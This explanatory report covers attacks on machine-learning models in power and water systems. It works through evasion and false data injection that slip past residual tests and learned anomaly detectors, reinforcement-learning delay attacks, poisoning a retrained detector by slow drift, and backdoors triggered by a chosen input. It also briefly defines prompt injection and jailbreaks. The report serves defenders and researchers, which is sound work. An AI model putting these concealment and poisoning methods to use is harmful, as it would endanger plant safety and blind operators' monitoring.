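# Attacks on AI in critical infrastructure, and how much security each use of AI needs

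## What counts as an attack on AI in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the set of services, such as electricity, water, transport and communications, whose failure would quickly endanger people or an economy. Their operators have used automation for decades, and many now also use artificial intelligence to forecast the next day's regional power demand, detect early signs of wear in pumps, sort company mail and look for intruders on their networks. An attacker can fool an AI model, corrupt it during training, or take it over once it is running. The consequences vary enormously with how the model is used. A wrong output might let a spam message through or shut down a generator for no reason, and preventing the shutdown justifies more spending.

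The model is only one part of a system that can go wrong. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes a chain in which one or more models turn inputs into a decision, a person may accept or reject it, and an action follows. An AI component is therefore a useful term for a learned model, with its data, software and connections, that forms part of a larger system. An attacker who fools the model may still fail to change what the system does. In Lohn's example, a self-driving car's vision model mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, but the car might still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic or because a fixed rule forbids it to cross a blind intersection at speed.

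### Operational technology and the layers of a plant

A utility's information technology (IT) handles mail, invoices and records, while its operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage such devices. The definition includes fire control and building management as well as industrial control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the same definition. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies.

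CISA and its partners distinguish strictly between safety and security. They use "safety" to mean physical safety, because equipment in a dam or a treatment works can injure people and destroy property. They use "security" to mean protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, change or disruption. An attack on AI in a plant starts as a security breach, and the worry is that it could lead to injuries or destroyed property.

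Much of a plant's automation involves no learning. Controllers run ladder logic, a way of programming fixed rules, and many safety systems (separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed) also use fixed logic. CISA counts these as AI in a broad sense but concentrates on machine learning, where a model learns a rule from examples. Because nobody wrote that rule down, it is hard to check it for flaws before an attacker finds them.

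Engineers usually draw a plant's network as a stack of levels, the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the head office at the top. Take a pumping station. At level 0 a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe and a motor drives the pump. At level 1 a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer, reads the sensor and speeds the motor up or slows it down. At level 2 operators watch the station on a screen and send commands through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. At level 3 a database that engineers call a historian stores readings from across the site. Levels 4 and 5 hold the ordinary business networks, where planners and accountants work with some of the same figures. CISA and its partners go through the levels and give examples of AI at each:

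| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI that CISA gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of data, from which predictive models learn or spot large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
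| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data together to detect threats |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast, a label or an alarm, mostly belong to levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which take in text and produce text, mostly belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. The table includes both established and possible uses, and does not count either. It still shows why no single attack threatens a whole plant. For example, a false pressure reading can mislead a model in a controller at level 1, while a maintenance report with hidden instructions can mislead a language model at level 4 but would not affect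 the controller's model, which does not take in text.

How close a model is to the machinery also matters. A model inside a controller can move a pump's motor directly, while a model in the office affects the pump only if a person or another program acts on its advice. This separation may weaken. CISA reports that OT vendors increasingly build AI into devices, for example models that predict grid frequency, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which announces a planned NIST profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, lists agents that respond autonomously to cyber incidents among the systems operators may use. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, usually over several steps. With the wrong permissions, an agent at the office levels could access plant systems.

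### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and plain failures

Suppose a water company's pumping station has an anomaly detector, a model that learns the station's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. One night the pressure falls, but the detector raises no alarm.

AI in critical infrastructure can fail without being attacked. For example, if a company replaces a pump, the readings may shift, and a detector trained on the old pump may no longer detect problems. CISA calls this drift, meaning that a model loses accuracy because it meets data that its training did not represent. Language models can also hallucinate, producing plausible but false answers. Too many false alarms can also do harm, because they distract operators and make them less attentive over time.

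An intruder may instead have used a language model to write an email that tricked an engineer into revealing a password, then logged in and switched the alarm off. The attacker used their own AI, and the company's detector worked as designed. The same break-in would have succeeded at a station with no AI. CISA mentions such AI-enabled attacks only briefly and expects their number to rise.

Someone attacks the AI if they manipulate sensor readings so that the anomaly detector treats a real fall in pressure as normal, or if they put falsified readings into its training data.

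These nights look alike from the control room but need different remedies. Regular tests on fresh data will catch most drift. They are much less useful for predicting how a model will do against an adversary, who looks for and supplies the input that the model handles worst. A detector can therefore score well on everyday tests and still have poor robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when someone is trying to fool it. Neither everyday tests nor robustness tests help against the stolen password, which requires ordinary account security.

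*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy of these attacks (AI 100-2), covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It excludes simple inaccuracy and leaves conventional cyberattacks on the platform beneath the model to other taxonomies. This is a good rule for naming attacks, but a plant operator cannot divide its defenses the same way, because the categories overlap in at least three places.

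A conventional network break-in can become an attack on AI. Lohn points out that an intruder can alter data stored on the network, and a model that later trains on the data will learn from the alterations. Lohn also stresses that an attacker can manipulate a model without entering the victim's system, by tampering with public data that developers use or by giving the finished product a crafted input. Good network security helps a great deal against break-ins but very little against crafted inputs.

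Retraining a detector to keep up with drift, the slow change in a plant's signals, can expose it to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors for industrial control systems whose owners often retrain them for this purpose on data from the running plant. An attacker who feeds in suitable false signals during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later. Retraining less often reduces this exposure but allows more drift.

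In a jailbreak, a user gets around a language model's restrictions, for example to get help writing malicious software. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an attack on the model, with misuse as its goal. The right label depends on whose model it is. If someone jailbreaks a public chatbot to write malicious software to use against a power company, the chatbot's developer has suffered an attack on AI, while the power company faces an attack that uses AI.

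### The main attacks, and what the attacker knows

Vocabulary is a practical problem in this field, since AI researchers, IT departments and plant engineers grew up with different terms. Sheh and Stanley include the harmonising of definitions among the tasks of the planned profile. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues already supplies definitions for the attacks themselves, dozens of them, and four cover most of what matters in infrastructure:

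- Evasion is altering the input of a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. The model itself stays as it was, and the alteration may be so slight that a person looking at the same input would notice nothing.
- Poisoning is altering the data from which a model learns so that it learns something wrong. The attacker may want the model to become useless in general, to fail on a few chosen cases, or to carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.
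- Model theft, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, is working out a model's structure or parameters by sending it queries and studying the answers. An exact copy is usually out of reach, but one that performs about as well on the same task can be enough to prepare other attacks.
- Prompt injection is placing instructions in text that a language model reads as data, so that it follows them. It works because these models receive instructions and data through a single channel, and the attacker may either type the text in or leave it in a document or web page that someone else's model will read.

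NIST uses "poisoning" somewhat more broadly, to include direct tampering with a model's parameters or training code. The taxonomy also sorts all these attacks by the damage they do. A breach of integrity makes the model give the wrong output, a breach of availability makes it slow or useless, and a breach of privacy leaks information about the model or its data. Plant operators will mostly worry about integrity, because a confident wrong answer is harder to notice than a model that has stopped altogether.

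The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design and settings. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and explain that researchers study the case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and observe the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, they might know the design but not the parameters, or they might have data similar to the training data and know which measurements the model uses.

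These labels are worth checking before believing any headline about a fooled model. A successful white-box attack on a plant's detector shows what a very well-informed insider might manage, but not whether a stranger could do it. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. That is true of a public chatbot or an online image classifier, but a model inside a level 1 controller normally has no public interface. Even a black-box attacker who wants to query it must first get into the plant's network or find a way to influence the sensors. A black-box attacker can also gain something close to white-box access by extracting a usable copy of the model, so secrecy alone is a weak defence.

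### Stakes and authority

Knowing which attacks are possible is not enough to decide how much protection an AI component needs. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because, they say, it depends heavily on the context and the application. NIST uses "risk" to mean a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The consequences depend on two properties of how the AI component is used.

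Stakes are how bad a wrong output can be, how fast it causes harm, and whether anyone can undo that harm. Authority is what the component may do without a person's approval, from advising to operating equipment. CISA similarly distinguishes more passive AI, whose recommendations engineers can feed into their existing change-approval procedures, from active AI, which directly influences control. With active AI, problems can escalate before operators know about them.

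CISA and its partners illustrate the stakes with a hypothetical company that wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk they list is that a faulty prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. Elsewhere, the guidance describes a predictive maintenance model that has read-only access to plant data and only makes recommendations. If those recommendations went into a weekly report, an attacker who forged signs of wear would make the company pay for an inspection and perhaps a part it did not need, but engineers would have days to check the machine and find it healthy.

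Now suppose the company connects the same model to the generator's breaker, so that a high enough fault score trips the generator, taking it off the grid at once. The model's parameters and accuracy are unchanged, but an attacker who forges the same signs of wear can now remove a power source at a chosen moment, before anyone has opened a report. If the company has installed copies of the model on many generators, a trick that works on one may well work on several. The model has the same weakness in both installations, but the harm an attacker can cause depends on how the model is used. A security certificate covering only the model would therefore be the same for both.

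Tampering with the weekly report could also be dangerous, because an attacker could hide real signs of wear instead of forging false ones, and the generator could then fail in service. CISA's hypothetical case leaves this out, although a missed failure could easily cost more than an early replacement. Staff who still inspect the generator themselves have a fair chance of catching what the model missed. If they rely on the model instead, its output may in practice determine what they do, even if it is officially only advice. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can overlook safety-related information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

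Stakes and authority also vary separately, and four uses of AI cover much of the range. A spam filter has almost complete authority to sort or discard messages, but a single mistake usually does little harm. AI in a power or water plant may only give advice or may adjust equipment itself, and its worst errors have physical effects. AI that defends networks looks for intruders and sometimes cuts off a machine or an account on its own, so intruders have a strong reason to learn how to fool it. AI used for attack finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's systems. It is often an agent with powerful tools, and anyone who hijacked it would gain those tools.

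## How can an attacker fool a model with false inputs?

Evasion leaves the model as it is and changes what goes into it. Suppose a finished model f receives an input x and gives the correct answer y. The attacker looks for an altered input, A(x), that meets two conditions:

f(A(x)) ≠ y  and  ‖A(x) − x‖ ≤ ε

The first condition requires the model's answer to be wrong. The second keeps the altered input within a distance ε of the original, so that a person or another program checking it has little reason to be suspicious. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "safe", replaces the first condition with f(A(x)) = safe. The definition covers forged pressure readings, spam reworded to pass a mail filter, and malware altered to pass a malware detector.

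The distance between an original input and an altered one can be measured in different ways. Someone tampering with a photograph may limit the largest change to any single pixel, while someone tampering with a plant's readings may care more about how many sensors they have to alter, because each one takes work to reach.

Small changes to an input can fool a model because their effects add up. A toy model might score a picture of 10,000 pixels by adding some brightness values and subtracting the rest, and raise an alarm if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows which pixels count positively can lower the score by 100 by darkening those pixels by 0.01 and brightening the others by 0.01. The same change to the readings of 82 sensors in a water plant would lower a similar model's score by only 0.82. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like this sum when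 the input changes only slightly.

A white-box attacker calculates how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each input value to find out which way to push that value. A black-box attacker can instead train a substitute model on similar data, find an input that fools it, and try that input on the real target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

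### Cameras and demand forecasts

A vehicle's camera is unusually exposed because anyone can change the scene in front of it without touching the vehicle, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Designing a sticker that fools the model is harder than altering an image file, because the camera sees the sign at many sizes and angles. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second, so a camera that takes 30 pictures a second records a sign roughly 90 times over the last 60 metres. A pattern that fools the model in one picture achieves little if the car's software combines the results of many. Even a consistent mistake may be harmless if radar or a fixed rule still stops the car, as in Lohn's example of the misread stop sign. The share of single pictures that a model misreads is therefore a poor guide to how often the car would do something dangerous.

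An attacker who targets a forecast of electricity demand tries to make its errors expensive, because the forecast has no label to get wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on a power-grid controller that receives a series of demand figures. The researchers, who knew the whole model, altered the series to raise the controller's costs. The costs rose by 8,500% on average, although a person looking at the altered demand curve would have noticed nothing. A percentage this large partly reflects how low the costs were before the attack, and few outsiders would know the model so well. In a more realistic experiment that the paper also summarises, attackers significantly damaged predictions in a power distribution network even when they had compromised only part of it.

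A badly wrong forecast soon shows up as a surplus or shortfall of power, because generation has to match real demand from minute to minute. The operator may pay heavily for emergency power, but will at least know that something is wrong.

### False readings that agree with one another

Sensor readings in a plant are usually related. If a pump moves water into a tank, the flow meter, the pump's power consumption and the tank level should all change together. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation by Sánchez Collado at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), argues that altered grid data is realistic only if it stays physically plausible and complies with the communication protocol. An attacker's false values must therefore obey the physics of the process and agree with the readings that the attacker cannot change, as well as stay within a distance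 ε.

Many published attacks are easier than this. The fast gradient sign method, which Moradpoor and colleagues used on data from a simulated water treatment plant, moves every value a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. The basic method doesn't ensure that a pump's current still matches the flow it produces, so an attack that works on recorded data may be impossible to carry out through real sensors.

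The simplest case of consistent falsification needs only three meters measuring the same flow. They read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9, and the operator takes their mean, 10.0, as the estimate. The differences between the readings and the estimate, called residuals, are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. Their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 0.14. Suppose an alarm goes off when this size exceeds 0.25. If the meters have a standard error of 0.1, that threshold would cause a false alarm slightly less than one time in twenty.

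If an attacker adds 2 to the first meter's reading, the estimate rises to 10.67 and the size of the residual to about 1.64, which sets off the alarm. If the attacker adds 2 to all three readings, they become 12.0, 12.1 and 11.9, and the estimate becomes 12.0. The residuals are still 0, 0.1 and −0.1, so the alarm does not go off even though the estimate is wrong by 2.

Controlling two of the three meters might also be enough. Adding 2 to the first two readings gives 12.0, 12.1 and 9.9, with an estimate of 11.33 and a residual of about 1.76. This sets off the alarm, but the true reading is now the one furthest from the estimate. Software that responds by dropping the furthest reading and recalculating will drop 9.9 and keep the two false readings, which differ by only 0.1.

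### False data injection in the power grid

A power grid's control centre runs a similar test on a much larger set of meters. It uses their measurements to calculate the state of the grid, such as the voltage at each bus (a junction where lines meet), in a process called state estimation. The results help operators decide what to do if a generator or line fails, so a wrong estimate can lead to wrong actions.

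Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to pass the test with false data. They used a simplified, linear description of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m measurements, x the list of n unknown state variables, and e the measurement errors. The matrix H gives the readings the meters should show for any state, and depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical impedance. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best and raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. For the three flow meters, H is a column of three ones, because each meter should show the flow itself.

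The attacker now adds a list of false values, a, to the measurements. If they choose

a = Hc

for any list of errors c, the false measurements are exactly what the meters would show if the true state had shifted by c. The best-fitting estimate therefore shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

‖z + a − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The residual has not changed, so if the original measurements passed the test, the false ones pass too. Adding 2 to all three flow meters was the case c = 2. Unlike the distance ε in ordinary evasion, c has no mathematical limit on its size, although an operator would presumably question an absurd value.

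In simulations of a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to compromise only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one state variable. The number is small because the voltage at one bus mainly affects nearby meters, and most entries in the matching column of H are zero.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know the configuration of the grid, which is generally hard to obtain, and must alter the measurements before the control centre uses them. Their equation also implies a defence. If the operator protects enough meters to determine the whole state from their readings alone, the only c that leaves all the protected readings unchanged is zero, so no undetectable attack of this kind is possible. In the three-meter example, protecting one meter is enough, provided that the software never discards its reading.

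### Adding a learned detector, and evading it

False data injection became an attack on AI when researchers added learned models to detect it, since state estimation itself uses only ordinary statistics. A false state can satisfy the grid's equations and still be very unusual for 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and a model trained on past measurements may detect this. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) reports that such detectors catch injections that pass the residual test, but that an attacker can hide the injection by adding a second, carefully chosen change. The combined change must still have the form Hc to pass the residual test, and it must also bring the detector's score below its alarm threshold. Because the residual test accepts any c, the attacker can search for one that also gets past the detector.

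Chen and colleagues propose replacing the single detector with a pool of neural networks whose decision boundaries vary at random, so that a change designed to fool one is less likely to fool the others. In simulations, the pool detected the hidden injections with an accuracy of up to 94.2%. Accuracy rose above 99% when they combined the pool with a physics-based defence, in which the operator slightly alters the electrical properties of the lines, making the attacker's copy of H out of date.

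Keeping H secret may give less protection than it once did. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that learns how power flows and voltages depend on one another from past measurements instead of from the grid's plans. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces false data and the other is trained to distinguish them from real data. The attack changes only the readings the attacker controls, and the researchers tested it against ten learned detectors and conventional checks. It averaged 18.69% on a score that combines stealth with physical impact, compared with 5.61% for the best rival attack. This score is not the probability that an attack on a working grid would succeed.

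Detectors in water systems have a similar weakness. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an anomaly detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Because it has trained only on normal operation, it reproduces normal readings closely and abnormal ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when

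(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² > θ

where xᵢ is the reading of sensor i, x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, and n is the number of sensors. The threshold θ is high enough that 99.5% of the errors in the training data fall below it, and the detector averages the error over a short period to avoid false alarms. This is very close to the residual test, with a neural network in place of the grid's equations. The attacker tries to change some of the readings so that the average error drops below θ while the physical process is still going wrong.

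The white-box attacker in these experiments could calculate the error for each sensor. They picked the sensor with the largest error, tried other values from its normal range, and repeated this until the detector classified the readings as safe or they ran out of attempts. The black-box attacker could not get this feedback, because a failed guess could raise the alarm. They recorded normal traffic, trained their own autoencoder on it, and used it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

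Erba and colleagues compared both methods with replay, in which the attacker simply sends recordings from an earlier, normal day. They used data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and from WADI, a physical water distribution testbed in Singapore, where they used 82 sensors. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack readings that it caught:

| Sensors the attacker can change | Data | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
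|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL (simulated) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | WADI (physical) | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | BATADAL (simulated) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those of one controller | WADI (physical) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On the WADI data, the white-box attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing only 4 of the 82 sensors. A black-box attacker who could read and change only one controller's sensors still cut it to 0.45. One who could change every sensor cut it to 0.24 after recording only 16 hours of normal operation. The black-box method also worked against two detectors that used different kinds of neural network.

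The researchers then installed the detector on the WADI testbed and disturbed the running process in five ways. The detector caught four of the five disturbances without concealment and none with either method of concealment. This is better evidence than a test on recorded data, because the false readings had to keep up with a running process. The black-box method took only about 5 milliseconds to calculate each set of readings. The test still favored the attacker, who could change every sensor's reading, and the researchers simulated the tampering instead of breaking into the sensor network.

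Some attackers may prefer to make a detector raise false alarms instead, which wear down operators' attention. In an experiment on another water testbed that Moradpoor and colleagues summarise, researchers increased false alarms by up to 80%.

### Does an attacker who controls the sensors need to fool the AI?

An attacker who can rewrite a plant's sensor readings may not need to fool a model, because they can already show the operators whatever they like. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged nuclear centrifuges by changing their speed, sent false readings to hide what it was doing and did not have to fool a learned model.

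The first two rows of the table support the objection. When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay reduced recall to 0 on the simulated data and 0.07 on the physical data. Replay did at least as well as the more sophisticated methods and required no calculation or knowledge of the detector. If all of a plant's sensor readings pass through one unprotected point, securing that point should come before defending against attacks on AI.

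Complete control may be hard to get, though. A pumping station can be kilometres from the reservoir it fills, with a different controller and connection, and an intruder may reach only one of the two sites. The remaining sensors still give true readings, which can contradict the false ones. A person watching dozens of screens could easily miss the contradiction, but a detector that has learned how the sensors' readings normally change together is designed to catch it. The attacker therefore has to get past the detector to stay hidden.

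The detector makes a crude attacker's work harder, and evasion is a way around that. On the simulated data, replaying some sensors' readings while leaving the others unaltered generally made the detector raise more alarms than before, until the attacker controlled about 95% of the sensors. One exception was replaying all the sensors of one controller together, which reduced recall to 0.36, perhaps because those readings still agreed with one another. On the physical testbed, the same approach left recall almost unchanged at 0.64, whereas the white-box attack reduced it to 0.12.

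Erba and colleagues note that authenticating all sensor signals, so that the receiver can tell whether someone has changed them, would eventually prevent this attack in the plant but would hinder normal operation. The results suggest first protecting a few sensors that reveal the state of the whole process. By the same reasoning as for the grid, this would hinder operation less. It would help only if the detector gave enough weight to a contradiction with those sensors, because an average over 82 sensors can hide a large error in one of them.

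### An attack that changes no readings

An attacker may be able to do damage without falsifying any values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built an attack that delays messages between a controller and its equipment without changing their contents. If the command to close a valve arrives late, slightly too much liquid flows into the tank. The controller has to correct for it, and over time the product gets worse and the valves do more work.

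The researchers tested the attack on a physical installation with industrial controllers and network equipment, in which a pump moves liquid from two storage tanks into a mixing tank. The attack consists of two programs trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. One chooses when to act and how long to delay messages, and the other chooses which messages to delay. The reward increases with the disturbance to the process and decreases with the chance of detection. They trained the programs in a simulation before running them on the real equipment.

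A cautious version of the attack, which made small changes over a long period, caused an average error of about 3% in the quantities the controller was meant to maintain. An aggressive version caused about 9%. The cautious version also made the valves and other moving parts operate about 8% more often. The researchers used this increase as a proxy for wear and did not show that any part failed early.

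Five detectors monitored the system, each a neural network of a different design (DenseNet, CNN, ResNet, LSTM and Transformer). Against an attacker who delayed messages at random, their recall ranged from 0.844 to 0.994. The trained attack reduced it by amounts that depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

- With black-box knowledge, Pasikhani and colleagues state a fall of 17.34% to 27.61%, although their detailed results include one of 29.78%. Recall was still around 0.70.
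- With grey-box knowledge, which included the types of detector but not their parameters, the stated fall was 28.96% to 69.24%. The upper figure looks like a misprint, because the other scores printed with it imply a recall of about 0.59, not 0.29. The next highest fall was 68.41%, so the range hardly changes.
- With white-box knowledge, the fall was up to 99.95%, and the detectors caught almost nothing.

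These falls are relative, so a drop from 0.844 to 0.698 counts as 17.34%. Recall alone understates the damage from the black-box attack, because precision, the share of alarms that were correct, also fell, from between 0.817 and 0.997 to about 0.51. The detectors still caught about 70% of the attack, but roughly half of their alarms were false, so an operator might well stop trusting them.

The white-box figure, by contrast, can overstate how easily the detectors are defeated, because it describes only the worst case. All the figures also assume that the attacker has already reached the connection between the controller and the equipment, which should be among the hardest places to reach in a well-run plant.

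Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to transfer best to batch processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, where normal variation can hide a small delay. In fast motion control and safety loops, a delay of a few milliseconds may be obvious or break a fixed limit. They tested only detectors based on neural networks, so their results don't show whether the attack would get past detectors that check fixed physical rules or measure a controller's magnetic emissions.

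Training the detectors on examples of the attack helped somewhat, though this kind of hardening has its own drawbacks. Recall rose from 0.28–0.37 to 0.43–0.50 against the cautious grey-box attack, but reached only 0.05–0.08 against a white-box attacker. The best combination of defences tested had an average recall of 0.52 across all types of attack, so it still missed nearly half. A plant that relied only on such a detector for protection would be taking a serious risk.

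### How explanations can help an attacker

An attacker who knows how a detector works can fool it much more easily, and one source of that knowledge is the explanations that operators ask for. An unexplained alarm is hard to act on, so some systems add explainable AI (XAI) tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. For example, a tool might attribute 60% of an alarm to a flow meter, 25% to a pump's current and 15% to a tank level. This would help an engineer decide to inspect the flow meter, but an attacker who saw it would also know to forge that meter's readings first.

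In smart-grid testbeds, Sánchez Collado studied models that detect intrusions, recognise disturbances in power quality and interpret images from industrial cameras. The dissertation concludes that explanations of a model's decisions reduce an attacker's uncertainty and help them choose which inputs to change. Explanations also help with poisoning and model theft, because an attacker who knows which inputs matter most can concentrate on those.

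In the white-box attack on the water detector, the attacker needed to know at each step which sensor had the largest error. A screen that ranks sensors by their contribution to an alarm would reveal much of the same information, even if the model's parameters stayed secret. However, the attacker would still have to see the screen while adjusting the readings, and each attempt that produced an explanation might also produce an alarm.

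Regulation may increase the exposure. Sánchez Collado points out that the European Union's AI Act emphasises transparency for high-risk systems, including those in energy networks, so auditors and outside contractors, as well as operators, may receive explanations. The dissertation's threat model assumes persistent and often state-backed attackers, who would have the patience to collect such material, though a less capable intruder may never obtain it.

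Operators need explanations to tell a failed sensor from an attack, so removing them altogether would be a poor solution. A plant could instead restrict the detailed rankings to the staff who investigate alarms and give other readers a summary. Sánchez Collado also tested a moving-target defence, similar in principle to the changing pool of grid detectors. It spreads a model's reliance over more inputs and removes fragile correlations, so knowing the most important input helps an attacker less. Sánchez Collado reports that this made intrusion detection significantly more robust without much extra computation.

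## How can an attacker corrupt a model before it is used?

An attacker who corrupts a model may only have to succeed once, while one who relies on evasion has to falsify the input every time they want a wrong answer. Every copy of the corrupted model also contains the fault.

A water company might build a model to predict pump failures from several years of readings in the site's historian, its data archive. Someone with access to the archive could delete the readings that came before past failures, or add false ones. Staff or contractors then label each stretch of readings as healthy or failing, and a dishonest labeller can teach the model that a failing bearing is healthy without changing any readings. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place also helps an intruder plan a more precise attack on the plant.

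The company may also use a model that somebody else trained. A language model that summarises maintenance reports has usually learned from a huge number of web pages, some of which strangers can edit. The downloaded model file and the software packages that run it can also carry malicious code. If the vendor later sends an updated model, an attacker who has broken into the vendor can reach every plant that installs it. If the company retrains its own model on live data, an attacker can also alter the model through the sensors that supply the data.

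These routes require very different access. Anyone can post on a public web page, while altering the archive takes a break-in or an insider. Altering live data may take access to only one remote sensor, which could be among the company's least guarded equipment.

### How slow changes shift what a detector accepts

Suppose a simple anomaly detector has an expected tank level of 50 cm and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 5 cm away from it. To keep up with drift, the owner retrains the detector every week on readings that raised no alarm, which moves the expected level halfway towards those readings. An attacker wants the detector to accept a false reading of 30 cm, which would make the controller keep filling a tank that is already full enough.

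A reading of 30 would set off the alarm, so in the first week the attacker reports 46. The detector accepts this, and retraining lowers its expected level to 48. In the second week the attacker reports 44, and the expected level falls to 46. After eight weeks the expected level is 34, so the detector accepts a reading of 30.

A detector this simple would now raise an alarm at the true level of 50. A neural network can learn to accept several patterns, so a more careful attacker tries to add the false pattern while keeping the normal ones. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

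minimise L(Y, w\*), where w\* results from training on D and P together

subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ

Y is the attack planned for later, D the genuine training data, P the false readings that the attacker adds, and w\* the parameters of the retrained detector. L measures how badly the detector reproduces the planned attack. g gives the score that sets off an alarm when it exceeds the threshold τ, and V is a set of normal readings. The attacker wants the retrained detector to reproduce the planned attack closely, without the false readings or normal operation setting off an alarm.

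Kravchik and colleagues solved this in two ways. Their interpolation method tries a reading halfway between the last accepted false reading and the target. If the detector raises an alarm, the method tries a smaller step. Otherwise, it retrains the detector and continues from there. Their back-gradient method works backwards through training to calculate how changing the false readings would alter the retrained detector.

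They tested both on recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down plant in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder, and the attacker controlled one sensor. In each of seven planned attacks, that sensor would report a false water level to make the controller empty or overfill a tank. The table shows how many attacks succeeded within 300 attempts at adding poison. A poisoning sample is a stretch of false readings long enough to cover the signal's natural cycle.

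| Readings the detector examines together | Interpolation: successes | Samples needed | Back-gradient: successes | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

The simpler method did at least as well in every row. The alarm threshold also mattered a great deal. Kravchik and colleagues scaled the readings to a range of 1 and used a threshold of 0.2 for four of the attacks, so the detector could be wrong by a fifth of the range without raising an alarm. They used 0.1 for the other three attacks, which account for ten of the eleven failures in the table. A threshold as low as 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this data, so a carefully tuned detector would probably have resisted better.

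An earlier preprint, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), used data from the same testbed and reached the opposite conclusion. Its autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Different settings might explain the disagreement, and an operator can't infer much from either result about a detector with other settings.

The successful experiment also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when its owner would retrain it. Many of the attacks needed more false data than the original training set contained, and an engineer might notice while the attacker was feeding it in. But the attacker needed less control over the plant than in some evasion experiments. Kravchik and colleagues point out that their attacker had to send the same false readings to the detector and the controller, while Erba's attackers could send different readings to each.

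### Backdoors and why accuracy tests miss them

If poisoning makes a detector worse in general, the detector will probably fail its next test. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally unless a particular trigger appears in its input. Suppose an attacker adds recordings to a training archive in which an unusual sequence of valve movements comes before a dangerous pressure, and labels them all "normal". The model may learn to treat any pressure as normal after that sequence. If the owner then tests the model on 10,000 recordings without the sequence, the attacker's change may not affect the score at all. A tester would find the fault only by knowing the sequence or producing it by chance.

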